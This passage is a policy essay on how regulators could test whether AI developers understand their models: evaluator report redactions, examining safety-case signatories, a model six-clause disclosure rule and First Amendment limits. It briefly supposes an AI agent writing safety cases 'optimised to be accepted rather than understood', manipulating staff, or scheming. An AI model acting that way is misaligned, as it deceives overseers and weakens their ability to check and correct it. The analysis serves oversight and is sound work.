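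Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over evaluators' reports, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, and that it usually removes secret details but lets reviewers say when it has made large cuts.

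Companies have a real reason to want confidentiality, because the details that would help a competitor are often the same ones that show how dangerous a model is. But some of the proposed safeguards would weaken the audits. Having company staff watch the evaluators at work would show the company what they were looking for. Another proposal, to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, would make it harder to compare developers and leave fewer auditors available for random assignment.

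METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

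A law could improve on this by requiring that the regulator receive the full report, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for some cases. The public would still see a redacted version, but the regulator, which has no stake in the developer's success, could check whether each redaction protected a trade secret or hid a bad result. The law could also give every auditor the right that METR had to obtain by negotiation, so that no developer could pass off a heavily redacted report as a complete one.

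## Can the people who sign be examined?

An auditor can check every claim in a safety case without learning whether anyone at the company could defend it. Now that AI can write such documents, a regulator that wants to know what the developer understands may have to question the people who sign them.

### Reports that nobody had to think through

Bloomfield's *Understanding: reframing automation and assurance* (2026) takes its term for this problem, "epistemic debt", from research on AI-assisted programming. A team builds up epistemic debt when its tools let it produce more than its members understand well enough to correct. Reviewers can build it up too, if they mistake a fluent document for one they have understood.

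No leading developer seems to have said how much of its safety documents it writes with AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", but that doesn't show that Claude drafted any of the report. AI does speed up official reports elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, when it used to take up to a day. The companies that sell these tools probably use them for their own paperwork too, but that is only an inference.

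AI developers also have a problem that aircraft makers don't, because the system being assessed may help write the assessment. Barrett and colleagues warn that an AI agent working inside a company could make a safety case too complex for the decision-maker to follow, or create pressure to accept it. They see examining people as a defence against documents "optimised to be accepted rather than understood".

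Outside reviewers often have little more than the document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered another part of the report and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The additional evidence gave METR firmer grounds to disagree, but METR was still judging the report's conclusions and not what the writers knew.

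Questioning signatories might reveal some gaps sooner. According to The Next Web (2026), the August report disclosed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded a verdict from the February report. An examiner in February could have asked, "Which uses of the model don't pass through the filters?" A signatory who didn't know would have had to find out.

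### A statement of what the signatory understands

Barrett and colleagues propose two documents. The first, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. It starts from a safety case in a format that Bloomfield (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, set out, in which evidence supports claims through steps that are as deductive as possible, so that "doubts have nowhere to hide". The experts who know the system then add four analyses:

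- whether the argument is consistent and survives objections
- whether there is trustworthy evidence behind each claim
- which simplifications the argument uses, and whether they are true enough for this decision
- whether the argument agrees with outside sources and, if not, why

The second document, the Personal Understanding Statement, comes from the decision-maker. Its main claim, based on the first document, is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". The decision-maker has to understand four things: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and what happens if it is wrong, and why this is the right decision to be making. Someone could master the first three and still fail on the fourth, for example by knowing everything about releasing a model with extra monitoring but never having considered a delay.

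For each of the four, the decision-maker shows that they can reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. The sample tests are about an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' software. The table gives one test of each ability, and all five tests are about the system and its surroundings.

| Ability | Test | To pass | Who marks it |
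|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | With the safety case closed, reconstruct how the agent could cause each of three kinds of harm | Match the case, and defend anything added to it | An expert on the case |
| Explain | Describe the system to a colleague without notes, then take 15 minutes of questions | The colleague can restate the dangers and safeguards, and no answer falls back on "The case says so" | The colleague |
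| Predict | Say how the risks would shift under six changes kept secret until the test, such as halving the capacity for human review | At least five answers are correct or well reasoned | An expert, possibly the one who chose the changes |
| Challenge | Find the two or three errors planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are | Find and explain them all (well-argued false alarms are allowed) | Probably the expert who planted them |
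| Revise | Suppose the measured effectiveness of a safeguard proves unreliable. Say which claims weaken, in what order, and what the smallest repair would be | Follow the method's rules on confidence | An expert on the case |

Two more tests deal directly with AI-written documents. In one, the decision-maker defends the case without AI assistance. In the other, they receive a convincing AI-generated argument with a logical flaw and must respond to it. In a third test, a small version of a registered prediction, they write down a forecast and a confidence level before each red-team result arrives.

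Some of the pass marks need tightening. Suppose each of the six predictions is whether a named claim would weaken or hold. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five right 11% of the time, and someone who is right 90% of the time would do so 89% of the time, a gap of 78 percentage points. But the test also accepts wrong answers that are "well-reasoned", and a fluent candidate is good at producing those. The error-finding test is also too easy to pass, because a candidate who objects to everything will include the planted errors, so the examiner should limit the number of objections.

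### Admitting what you don't understand

Nobody can reconstruct a whole safety case alone, so the method allows what it calls warranted deference. The decision-maker may rely on a part they can't reproduce if they know what it does in the argument. They must mark every such part and explain why they trust the people who wrote it.

They also keep a register of what they don't understand. For each item, they state how well they understand it and whether their decision depends on it. If the decision depends on it, they must learn more, justify relying on somebody else, or not decide. Otherwise, they record the gap and move on.

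One entry from the RobotCorp exercise shows how useful this can be. The safety case aimed for a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the person studying the decision admitted having no idea where that figure came from. Nobody had derived it, according to the team's own list of objections to the case. A signatory who merely approved the document would have signed off on a figure that had no source.

Another entry shows a limit of the method. The person studying the system knew only the role of Gemini 2.5's internal architecture and judged, with some hesitation, that the decision didn't depend on knowing more. That is reasonable for a customer whose safeguards are meant to work whatever the model is like. If the developer's own signatory wrote the same entry, they would be admitting that they didn't understand their model well enough. The method tests whether someone understands a decision and the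 argument for it, so it tests their understanding of the model's behaviour only if the argument relies on that behaviour. A regulator would have to add questions about the model itself.

### What the two trials found

Four people with backgrounds including safety engineering and philosophy worked on RobotCorp for 12 weeks, with help from Bloomfield, who devised the method. They began with Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 lacked the abilities needed to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its users. They found that RobotCorp couldn't rely on this argument, because it depended on Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get. Reviewers also took its threshold for severe harm to be over $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team then changed its question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in safeguards.

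Barrett and colleagues say their main finding is that trying to justify one's understanding improves the decision and the system. The evidence is mixed. The doubts about Google's argument came from a review at the start of the project, before most of the new analyses, and no second team analysed RobotCorp with ordinary methods for comparison. The check against outside sources more plausibly added something. When the team read British government guidance on disloyal employees, they realised their case had not considered that the agent might manipulate staff or help someone else get into the company's systems.

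Nobody has taken the tests, so the trial gives no estimate of how often informed or uninformed people would pass. Each team member wrote a set of tests for one of the four things to be understood, and the sets are uneven. The set on the safety argument has no finished test of revision. The sets on the decision and its framing leave much of the marking to the candidate or to a consensus of the project group, and such marking would be worthless to a regulator.

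Writing the statements made the team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had built themselves. One was worried by how complete the safety argument seemed, because a good argument "can produce the feeling of understanding faster than the understanding actually arrives". The team members were volunteers with nothing to lose by being honest, and an executive whose product launch depended on the register might leave more out of it.

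The second trial used an argument with much higher stakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligent AI built with present techniques would cause human extinction, and calls for a treaty to prevent it. The team sketched an Understanding Basis but ran out of time for a Personal Understanding Statement. They expected that heads of government would mostly have to judge whether someone else understood the issue. Trusting another person's understanding is harder to justify when nobody has experience of the system because it doesn't exist.

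### A conference that asks authors to explain themselves

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is already trying a simpler test. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. The organisers worry about authors who can't answer basic questions about their own results. They therefore require a video with every submission to the 2027 conference, along with public papers, named authors and a limit of five papers per author. The 99 members of the programme committee voted for these rules after long debate, and the organisers call them experiments.

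STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20 to 30 minute video on the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. A listed author must present the work and be visible in the video. AI may help with the slides and editing but may not give the talk. A paper without a video by 16 November 2026 counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

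Huiberts (2026) recalls in *The STOC Video* that STOC has asked authors for videos since 2020, originally because of Covid. The committee now treats the videos as evidence of understanding.

Almost no results are available yet. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list showed 1,665 in early November, before the videos were due, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two conferences. The rules didn't prevent this increase, though it might have been larger without them. Authors will learn the decisions on 1 February 2027, according to STOC's *Call for Papers*, but outsiders won't be able to compare the decisions with the talks because the videos stay private.

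The videos' obvious weakness is that nobody asks questions. An author who doesn't understand a proof can read out a script that an AI wrote, and record it again until it sounds natural. The format tests only the ability to explain, which is probably the easiest of the five to fake. People who do understand can also do badly if they are nervous or speak poor English. The videos' great advantage is that they are quick to check. Watching all 1,665 would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each committee member. A regulator with a dozen or so developers to examine would easily have time for live questions.

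Other conferences have chosen rules that test less. NeurIPS (2026) requires authors in its position paper track to attest that people substantially wrote the text. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has dropped its ban on AI-generated text, and authors must now disclose such use and take full responsibility for the work (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). A disclosure law could easily copy either rule, but neither would show much about whether the signer understands the model. A person can write a safety case without understanding the model, and an engineer who knows the model well may sensibly let an AI write up the findings.

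### Coaching and confident talk

Companies would coach their signatories, as they coach witnesses. Coaching works well if the questions are predictable. If the examiner draws six changes at random from a list of 100, a signatory who has learned the answers for 60 of them and gets the rest wrong would score at least five out of six less than a quarter of the time. To pass reliably, they would have to learn nearly the whole list, and by then they would know a fair amount about how the model responds to change. They might still have memorised answers without reasons, so the examiner should follow each answer with a variation that isn't on the list.

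Articulate people who know little are a bigger danger than coached ones, because examiners tend to enjoy listening to them. The remedy is to give as few marks as possible for how an answer sounds. The examiner might ask, "If we translate these 50 requests into Swahili, how many will the model refuse?", record the signatory's answer, and then run the model to check it. A good explanation would not make up for a wrong number. This also helps shy experts, who can write the answer on paper.

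As with registered predictions, the questions have to be about things the company hasn't already measured, and the signatory has to answer them in a supervised room without AI.

### When hundreds of people share the knowledge

A chief executive can't be expected to know why a model refuses one request and answers another. Barrett and colleagues describe a chain in which the chief executive relies on the chief technology officer, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. They leave open how anyone could show that such a chain is sound. If each of the three acts of trust is justified 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three are justified only 73% of the time. This kind of trust failed on the Nimrod, when the independent adviser signed off reports it hadn't read.

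An examiner could require the executive to say who knows the answer, why that person is reliable, and what the company would do if that person were wrong. The examiner would then question that person the same day, before the two could compare notes. One of the RobotCorp tests also examines this kind of reliance. The decision-maker learns that the technical team never properly understood a risk that the decision-maker had accepted on the team's word, and has to say how this changes the decision. An executive who can't think of anything that would change probably hasn't been relying on the team's judgement.

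This approach also gives the company a fair way to pass. Its knowledge can stay spread over many people, as long as the signatory can lead the examiner to someone who knows the answer. The examiner would learn most when no such person exists, for example because the engineer who understood the refusals has left.

### Examiners who know less than the candidate

A government examiner can test the people who sign a disclosure without matching their expertise, as long as the examiner has a way to check their answers. This matters because the engineers who built a model will nearly always know more about it than the examiner does. The examiner can ask a signatory to predict what the model will do, then run it. The examiner can also have someone secretly change three figures in a safety case and ask the signatory to find them. A listener with no technical background is the right judge of whether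 an explanation made sense, but not of whether it was true.

Tests of reasoning and revision are harder to mark, because the marker has to tell a good argument from one that is merely plausible. In the RobotCorp tests, the marker is someone who knows the case well, and at a real developer that would usually be a colleague of the candidate. A regulator could use outside auditors who have already spent weeks with the model, if the developer didn't choose them. Until it has such people, it would do better to rely on questions whose answers can be checked against the model.

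## How could the rule be written, and should it be adopted now?

Several of the tests discussed so far could fit into one short rule. The version below is an illustration built from published proposals, and no legislature has considered it in this form. It would apply to the large developers that the state laws already cover, and it assumes the regulator has access to a fixed version of each model.

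1. For each claim about the model, the developer must state the quantity, the conditions, the threshold and its assumptions, and say what observation would refute each assumption.
2. The regulator will choose behaviours and new test conditions. Before anyone runs the tests, the developer must lodge a probability for each outcome. Its forecasts must beat a baseline forecaster by a margin the regulator has announced.
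3. For each serious failure in the past year, the developer must explain in two pages what in the model caused it. Outsiders who read the explanation must predict the model's behaviour in related new cases better than outsiders who don't.
4. An auditor whom the regulator assigns and pays will arrive without notice, and check every claim on which the safety conclusion depends and a random sample of other claims and test logs.
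5. The people who sign, and those they rely on, must answer unseen questions in a supervised room without AI. The regulator will mark most answers by running the model.
6. The developer must list up to 20 things it doesn't understand about the model and say whether its decision to release depends on each. It must also forecast how many serious failures in the next six months will fall outside the list.

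A developer that fails may still sell its model, but under the fixed precautions suggested earlier, which a pass relaxes.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer describe a petroleum industry counterpart to the register in clause 6 in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Oil companies often distinguish known risks from unknown ones. A known risk is on file, with either a plan to reduce it or a manager's signature accepting it. An unknown risk is one the company had not expected, even if some employee had. Investigators of accidents and near misses try to turn unknown risks into known ones.

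Collman and his co-authors also want developers to estimate the risk from dangers nobody has thought of. A developer could invent such a number, so clause 6 requires one that can be checked against later events. If a developer forecasts two failures outside its list and eleven occur, it has underestimated how much it doesn't know. The list is limited to 20 entries so that a developer can't include every failure imaginable, as companies do with business risks.

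### Two fictional developers

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each have a model that refuses 94% of the same set of harmful prompts. Alder knows that a few alarming words trigger its model's refusals, while Birch knows only the refusal rate.

Alder and Birch can both file the 94% figure correctly, so clause 1 hardly distinguishes them. For clause 2, the regulator rewrites the prompts in innocent terms and asks each to forecast the new rate. Alder forecasts a fall to about 40% and is nearly right. Birch forecasts 92%, because the rate has barely changed in its own tests.

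Each developer must then explain why its model once told a user how to make a toxic gas. Alder's explanation helps outsiders predict which similar requests will succeed. Birch writes that "safety training did not fully generalise to this phrasing", which is true of almost any such failure and helps nobody predict the next one. Birch keeps tidy records, so the auditor finds few errors. Its signatory speaks well in the examination but gets most of the numbers wrong. Birch copies a list of open problems from a research survey into the register.

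The pass rates below are guesses. Birch's are higher than chance because Birch can run its model, hire good testers and coach its staff.

| Clause | Alder passes | Birch passes | What could get Birch through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claims and assumptions | 95% | 80% | Careful measurement and copied assumptions |
| 2. Predictions | 90% | 25% | Having already tested something similar |
| 3. Past failures | 80% | 35% | Close observation of what the model does |
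| 4. Spot checks | 95% | 60% | Good records |
| 5. Examination | 85% | 30% | Coaching |
| 6. Register | 95% | 85% | Published lists of open problems |

If the results are independent, the chance of passing all six clauses is the product of the rates:

Alder: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.52

Birch: 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.35 × 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.85 ≈ 0.011

A pass would be strong evidence that a developer is informed. A regulator who initially believed that one developer in five is informed would put the chance at 92% for a developer that passed. But Alder fails nearly half the time, although it understands its model and no single clause is very hard for it. If the regulator allowed one failure in six, Alder would pass 89% of the time and Birch 10%.

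### When one skill passes every clause

Results on the different clauses won't be independent, because a developer with money can buy better measurements, records and coaching, which help with most of the clauses at once.

Suppose half the developers of each kind are especially well prepared, but the average pass rate for each clause is the same as before. Among developers like Birch, the well-prepared half pass the six clauses 95%, 45%, 60%, 90%, 55% and 95% of the time, and the rest pass them 65%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 5% and 75% of the time. Among developers like Alder, the rates are 99%, 98%, 95%, 99%, 97% and 99% for the well-prepared half, and 91%, 82%, 65%, 91%, 73% and 91% for the rest. If results on the clauses were fully correlated, any developer that passed its hardest clause would pass them all.

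| Correlation and pass mark | Informed who pass | Uninformed who pass | Separation | Chance the developer is informed, after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, all six clauses | 52% | 1.1% | 51 points | 92% |
| Partial, all six clauses | 58% | 6.0% | 52 points | 71% |
| Full, all six clauses | 80% | 25% | 55 points | 44% |
| None, one failure allowed | 89% | 10% | 79 points | 69% |
| Partial, one failure allowed | 85% | 24% | 61 points | 47% |

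Correlation between the clauses' results barely changes the separation between informed and uninformed developers when they must pass every clause, because it helps both groups pass. But it makes a pass much weaker evidence of understanding. With full correlation, five of the six clauses add nothing. Assuming the results are independent also makes allowing one failure look much better than it would be in practice, so the regulator should measure the correlation before deciding how many failures to allow.

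Making the clauses depend on different skills can reduce the correlation. Birch's testers could prepare for clauses 2 and 5 together if both covered refusals in other languages. Doing so would be harder if clause 2 covered refusals and clause 5 covered what happens when an examiner switches off part of the model.

### Making precise answers safer than vague ones

Under current law, a vague claim is safer for a developer than a precise one. Collman and colleagues add that an honest estimate of total risk could frighten investors and lead politicians to ask whether the company should exist. They note that NASA, by contrast, often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure.

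In the United States, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 tried to protect companies that make forecasts. It created a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which shareholders can't win damages over a forecast that proves wrong. A company has two main ways to qualify. It can label the statement as a forecast and add "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. If it doesn't, it is still protected unless shareholders can prove that whoever made the forecast actually knew it was false.

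Each route has a bad side effect. The first encourages the boilerplate warnings found in annual reports. Courts can reject warnings that are too general, but the second route may still protect the company. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), a federal appeals court found the company's warnings about its risky bonds too vague, but American Express won because the shareholders had not adequately alleged that it knew its forecast was false. The second route therefore favors a company that never examines its bonds.

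A safe harbour for AI developers should therefore not protect a developer for including warnings or for being ignorant. It could cover any forecast that gives a probability, reaches the regulator before the test and comes with all the relevant results the developer already has. If no result could contradict a statement, the rule should treat it as if the developer had filed nothing. The banks' backtest already treats missing figures in a similar way.

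| What the developer files | Fine | Effect on precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or a statement that no result could contradict | Yes | None |
| "We don't know", with an entry in the register | No | None |
| A precise forecast that proves wrong | No | None |
| A precise forecast that proves right | No | Looser for that behaviour |
| A statement it knew was false, or a forecast that left out relevant results | Yes, the largest | Tighter |

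An uninformed developer would lose nothing by guessing under this scheme. That is acceptable because guesses will rarely beat the baseline by the required margin, and the regulator can see from them how little the developer knows.

AB 587, the California social media law at issue in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), set the same maximum penalty of $15,000 per violation per day for materially omitting required information and for misrepresenting it. Courts had to consider whether the company had made a reasonable, good-faith attempt to comply. Equal penalties are better than no penalty for omissions, but a company that answers still takes on extra legal risk, because other people can use its answer in lawsuits.

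That worry matters most when a developer decides whether to look for flaws. Suppose declaring a flaw would cost $3 million in lawsuits and delay, and an auditor has a 30% chance of finding it if the developer says nothing. Declaring is cheaper only if the penalty for an undeclared flaw exceeds $3 million ÷ 0.3, or $10 million. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation. A legislature could raise the penalty, pay for more thorough audits or make declaring cheaper.

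Aviation has a precedent for the last option. American pilots who accidentally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a confidential system that NASA runs. A similar rule for AI could stop plaintiffs from using a registered forecast or a register entry as evidence in court. Plaintiffs should still be able to prove the same facts from other records. Otherwise, developers would register the most damaging facts to keep them out of court.

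### Can an American state compel a forecast?

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish information also regulates its speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that a court might apply:

- Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it. Few laws survive.
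- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. It requires a substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary.
- The most lenient standard, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Most disclosure laws survive it.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* shows how a disclosure law can fall under the first standard. AB 587 required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. California called this a transparency measure about a product. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked those provisions in September 2024. Judge Milan Smith wrote that a platform's existing policies may be commercial speech, but its "opinions about and reasons for those policies are different in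 character and kind". Smith suggested that requiring companies to disclose a sample of removed posts, without explaining the removals, might be a less restrictive alternative, but he took no position on whether even that would be constitutional.

This suggestion is awkward for a rule that tests understanding, because anyone can supply a sample without the knowledge needed to explain it.

A more recent ruling on two Californian climate laws, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (Ninth Circuit, 9 November 2026), deals directly with forecasts. The court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but found that it probably can't make them report emissions by their suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of their financial risk from climate change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions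 Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court distinguished factual reports of past emissions from "predictive judgments" about matters such as future legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage. It also objected that companies would have to say how climate change should influence their strategy.

WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority comparing a company's own emissions figures to "product warnings in capital markets". The panel was divided and ruled only on which claims are likely to succeed, so a later court could change the result.

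The first test of an AI disclosure law is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's law on training data. On 4 March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He treated the training data summaries it requires as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, and the district court has paused its proceedings.

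Opinions differ on how worried legislators should be. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. Sokhansanj and Arnold think AI transparency laws remain viable, but advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, tie disclosures to the product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue.

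Their advice is sensible, but it conflicts with the purpose of the model rule, because a developer who doesn't understand its model can look up and report facts as well as one who does. The six clauses carry different legal risks. Measured refusal rates and test logs are facts about a company's own product, much like figures for its own emissions. A forecast of the refusal rate on a set of prompts is harder to classify. It is a compelled prediction, but it concerns the company's own model and raises no political question, and a test can check it within days. A forecast of how much harm users will do is riskier because it concerns other people's conduct, as the supplier and customer emissions did. The riskiest demand would be for a statement that the model's dangers are acceptable, but the model rule doesn't require one.

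Clause 3 needs careful wording for the same reason. It asks what in the model produced a harmful answer, which is a question about a machine. If it asked why the company had chosen its policy on such answers, it would come close to what the court rejected in *X Corp.*

A legislature could reduce the risk further by imposing the precautions on every large developer and relaxing them for those that volunteer for the tests and pass. In *Sanchez*, the court named direct regulation and incentives for voluntary disclosure as less restrictive alternatives. Some risk would remain, because American courts also limit what a government may demand in exchange for a benefit. The clauses should therefore also be written so that each can operate without the others. In both *X Corp.* and *Sanchez*, the appeals court sent the case back for a decision on whether the rest of the law could stand without the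 provisions it had rejected.

The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, and the First Amendment doesn't apply in the EU, whose code already calls for forecasts from developers.

### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

xAI also objects to AB 2013 on grounds of trade secrecy. It told the district court that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protections, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), and argues that this would amount to taking its property without compensation. In its latest filing, it says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

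Answers to the model rule would often be more sensitive than a summary of training data. An accurate explanation of why a model refuses dangerous requests is also a guide to getting around the refusals. The developer should therefore file its full answers with the regulator in confidence. The public could see the number of questions, the score on each clause, the baseline's score and a description of whatever the regulator withheld. The public could also see the questions once they were no longer useful to attackers. The developer would also publish a hash of each confidential file, so that it couldn't quietly replace the file later.

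Confidential filing should weaken the complaint about trade secrets, provided the law specifies from the start what will become public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property, but that a company had no claim over data it submitted knowing that the law allowed the government to disclose them. A company could have a claim only where the government had promised secrecy and then broken that promise.

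Keeping the reports confidential won't remove the First Amendment problem. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe another California law, which required online businesses to report on the risks their products posed to children. The businesses would have sent those reports to the attorney general in confidence, but the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny because the businesses would have had to give opinions about harm.

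Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the regulator had asked easy questions or marked generously. The legislature could let a second body, such as a national audit office, read a random sample of the confidential files and publish its view of the marking.

### Is it too early?

Hubinger, who proposed judging developers by how well they understand their models, argued in a later discussion of companies' safety frameworks that it is too early to define the measure. He thought any measure defined now would be easy to game, because nobody has a measure of understanding that is hard to game. He would rather leave a gap and say explicitly that nobody yet knows how to fill it. He wanted governments to make tests of understanding mandatory once solid ones existed.

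A critic in the same discussion replied that the tests could be necessary whether or not they exist. If developers can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe nobody has foreseen, the critic argued, they should pause until they can. Defining the standard later also suggests that companies will choose the strictest standard they can meet, which may not be strict enough. The critic most feared that people would accept a vague promise now, expecting it to force a pause later. When that time came, companies would interpret the promise differently, and governments would support them for doing everything practical. Hubinger agreed that this was a serious danger and hoped that public scrutiny would help.

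The two positions are easier to reconcile in a statute than in a company's policy, because a statute can fix the duty, the consequences of failure and the starting date, and leave the regulator to replace the tests as better ones appear. Hubinger's objection applies less to clauses 2 and 5, because they use new questions each time, which a developer cannot study in advance, and the model's behaviour determines the right answers. It applies more to clause 3, because researchers have not agreed on how to score an explanation. The pause the critic demands is a separate policy, and a legislature that wants one should enact it openly.

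The opposite objection is that a strict test of understanding would ban AI in practice. One commenter on *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* asked whether the test would outlaw a program that reads handwritten digits, since it is hard to predict whether the program will mistake a badly drawn 9 for an 8. Another thought that no nuclear power would give up a decisive technology just because its rivals had agreed to do the same, and that a country that did so would lose its independence. A third doubted that officials would restrict such a valuable industry without a clear explanation of how predicting a model's next word protects citizens.

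The model rule avoids the first problem by covering only large frontier developers. It partly addresses the third by testing behaviours that matter to the public, such as refusals of dangerous requests. The second is harder to address. A developer that fails can keep selling its model, but the precautions might still ruin some products. If they required a person to approve every action, an AI agent meant to work overnight would be nearly worthless. If only one country imposed such precautions, its developers would be at a disadvantage, and banks have already used that argument to delay their own test.

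The rule could also favour the largest companies. A $1 million audit would cost a developer just above the $500 million threshold 0.2% of its revenue, but a developer with revenue of $10 billion only 0.01%. Rich developers can also buy the preparation that makes the clauses correlated. To reduce these advantages, the regulator could charge fees in proportion to revenue, run the tests on its own computers, and ask fewer questions of a company with one model than of a company with ten. These measures wouldn't help a small company whose only expert on the model had just left, but that company really would understand its model less well.

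### Two ways to phase the rule in

The regulator could set a reporting-only period, in which developers take the tests and the regulator publishes the scores, but nobody's precautions change. It would use this time to find out how often informed and uninformed people pass, because any such figures are currently guesses, like those for Alder and Birch.

The regulator couldn't learn how often informed and uninformed developers would pass from the developers alone, since there are few of them and nobody knows which are informed. It could hire teams of good writers, give them AI tools and public documents but no knowledge of the model, and see how often they pass. If none of 30 such teams passed, the regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten would. To estimate the pass rate for informed developers, it could test researchers who had spent months studying a smaller model.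 The uninformed teams would be imperfect stand-ins, because a real developer that doesn't understand its model can still run it in advance, so some of those teams should be able to run it too.

Such evidence would also help in court, because under intermediate scrutiny a state has to show that its law directly advances its aim. According to WilmerHale, the court in *Sanchez* credited studies showing that requiring companies to report their own emissions had cut those emissions by about 7% to 8%. No comparable studies exist for tests of whether developers understand their models.

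The trial period might never end. European and British regulators, for example, have repeatedly delayed the banks' test. To prevent this, the statute could make the rule binding after two years unless the regulator published evidence that too many informed developers failed or too many uninformed ones passed.

The rule could instead link its requirements to what the model can do, as Hubinger proposed. The developer of a model with little dangerous ability might have to pass only clauses 1 and 4. If outside testers found that the model could substantially help with a serious cyberattack, its developer would also have to pass clauses 2, 3 and 5 for behaviour related to that ability. This would spare developers of harmless models the extra work and focus effort where a mistake would be worst. But it relies on ability tests, which can underestimate a model. The developer also gains from a low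 score, so it shouldn't run the deciding test itself.

A capability trigger could also be met before anyone has a good test of understanding for the behaviour in question. The statute should say in advance that the precautions stay in place until such a test exists. Developers would then need to plan for a period when they can't fully use their best model, which they have little reason to do voluntarily. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic promised in its original safety framework to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, but had removed this promise by March 2025. No other framework they reviewed had included one.
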